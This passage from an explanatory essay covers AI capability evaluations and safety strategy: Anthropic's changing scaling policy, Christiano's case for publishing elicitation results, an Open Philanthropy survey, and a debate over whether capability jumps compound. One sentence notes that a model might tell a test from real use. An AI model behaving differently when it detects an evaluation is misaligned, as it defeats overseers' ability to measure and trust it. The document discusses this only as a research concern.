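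Company policies have become less specific about thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive one and then a decision about the model's level.

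The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the argument must also cover stolen or modified weights, so it has to take later elicitation into account. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would like outside bodies to judge the arguments. It does not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

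Companies can adapt an argument to a new scaffold more easily than a fixed number. But outsiders find it much harder to check whether an argument is strong than whether a score plus a margin is above a threshold. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, because California, New York and the European Union all built on company frameworks when they wrote their laws on advanced AI.

### Whether to publish

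Christiano argued in July 2023 that evaluators who discover how to get more out of a model should usually share what they find. He wanted them to publish their tasks, results and observations about agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design if these were hard to separate from the results. A few days later, METR's predecessor published some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but withheld the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought the organization should eventually become much more open.

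Christiano's main reason is that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak will not protect it well against theft, and may assume the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

Christiano expected the harm from acceleration to be smaller because the people who push hardest for faster progress already know what models can do and are running into shortages of chips and trained staff, while outsiders have more to learn. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. The essay gives no way to check that ratio, and he concedes that gains in understanding are hard to measure.

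He also believed that most safety researchers agreed with him, and wrote that he would become more sceptical if they didn't. Open Philanthropy tested something close to this in September 2023. It planned to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world, and expected this to bring powerful AI somewhat closer. It first asked 47 experienced people in the field whether the plan would do more good than harm. It wanted to guard against the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people could each take a risky step alone, whoever most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it.

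Thirty people replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four did not know. Even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would have been a narrow majority of the 47 people asked. But the replies were not anonymous, the invitation began by stating what the organisation wanted to do, and a reader objected that the invitation's author had a lot of influence over funding in the field. The author also disclosed being married to Christiano.

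Support also depended on the details. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but thought it would be bad if the money paid for a $5 million run to train advanced models on games. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no idea, because he thought evaluations might create a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous findings.

#### The case for holding back

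Conjecture had made the opposite argument earlier in 2023, in the post that cited the slow spread of chain of thought. It rejected the idea that using up an overhang helps safety. It argued that drawing out a hidden ability and discovering a new one are the same activity, and that without a theory of which abilities are safe, each advance is a gamble. It also rejected the excuse that someone else would soon do the same work, because if every safety researcher reasoned that way, their small accelerations would add up.

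Conjecture therefore wanted a much higher standard of proof for work that advances capabilities. Such work brings money, prestige and publications, so people will come up with plausible justifications for it whether or not it is wise, and any one group can go ahead without the others' consent. In the discussion that followed, Conjecture said it was mainly worried about deliberate acceleration in the name of safety, and less about by-products of safety research.

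Rohin Shah replied that these incentives did not match his experience at DeepMind or at an academic safety centre. Another critic guessed that the harm from faster capabilities came to about 1% of the value of the safety work. The same critic estimated that giving up 30% of possible research topics would set safety work back at least two to four times as much as doing 30% less of everything, because the remaining topics would become crowded. These numbers are guesses too, but they show that avoiding capability gains can also hold back safety work.

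### Does a small push grow over time?

In the dispute over chain of thought, Conjecture argued that a small early push compounds exponentially, and Shah replied that it only shifts the exponential curve earlier. Conjecture defended its view with the example of an extra $2 billion of investment, which becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years of 20% annual growth.

A one-time jump in capability does compound, but so does the progress that would have happened without it. Suppose capability starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and someone makes a year's worth of progress at once. A milestone of 1,000 units that was about ten years away is now about nine years away. The gap between the curves with and without the jump grows from 1 unit at the start to about 1,000 units after ten years, which is why Conjecture's graph looks alarming, but the world without the jump is never more than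 a year behind.

The investment example works the same way. If total investment is $100 billion (an invented figure) and grows by 20% a year, an extra $2 billion puts investment about 40 days ahead of schedule. Ten years later, the extra money has grown to $12.4 billion, but the original $100 billion has grown to $619 billion, so the lead is still about 40 days.

One commenter suggested that compounding might matter if progress is faster than exponential. On such a curve, the same percentage gain does save more time if it comes early, because the field is slower then. But as long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, a jump saves exactly the time the field would have taken to make it. In Conjecture's graph, a "small increase" in capability seemed to have a large effect mostly because the increase was in fact large. It was roughly a doubling, which saved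 a third to a half of the time remaining before the catastrophe in the graph.

A push that moves AI forward by a year could still gain more than a year overall if it attracted investors who made later progress faster. It would gain less if other work, such as building chip factories or training researchers, took the same time regardless. Christiano expects the second effect to be larger, which is why he thinks half of each day gained is lost later. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, offered some preliminary evidence against both effects. In past data on AI and other technologies, a large advance appeared to make no difference to the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, AI would stay one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

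Christiano and Conjecture disagreed less on the overall question than their argument about curves suggests. Christiano thought faster progress had probably gone from good to bad around GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change around GPT-2. But Christiano thought RLHF and chain of thought were especially poor things to hold back, because they are fairly obvious and quick to adopt. A field that had missed them would catch up quickly once it needed them, perhaps when its models were already dangerous.

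For the same reason, an easy technique that others would have found within months can have sped up the field by only months. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that safety-minded people did harm is that they helped train large language models, and another participant in these debates named GPT-3. Some of its developers cared about safety, but they deliberately set out to build a much more capable model rather than speeding up AI by accident while working on safety. By showing what scale could do, they may have persuaded the rest of the field to spend money on it sooner.
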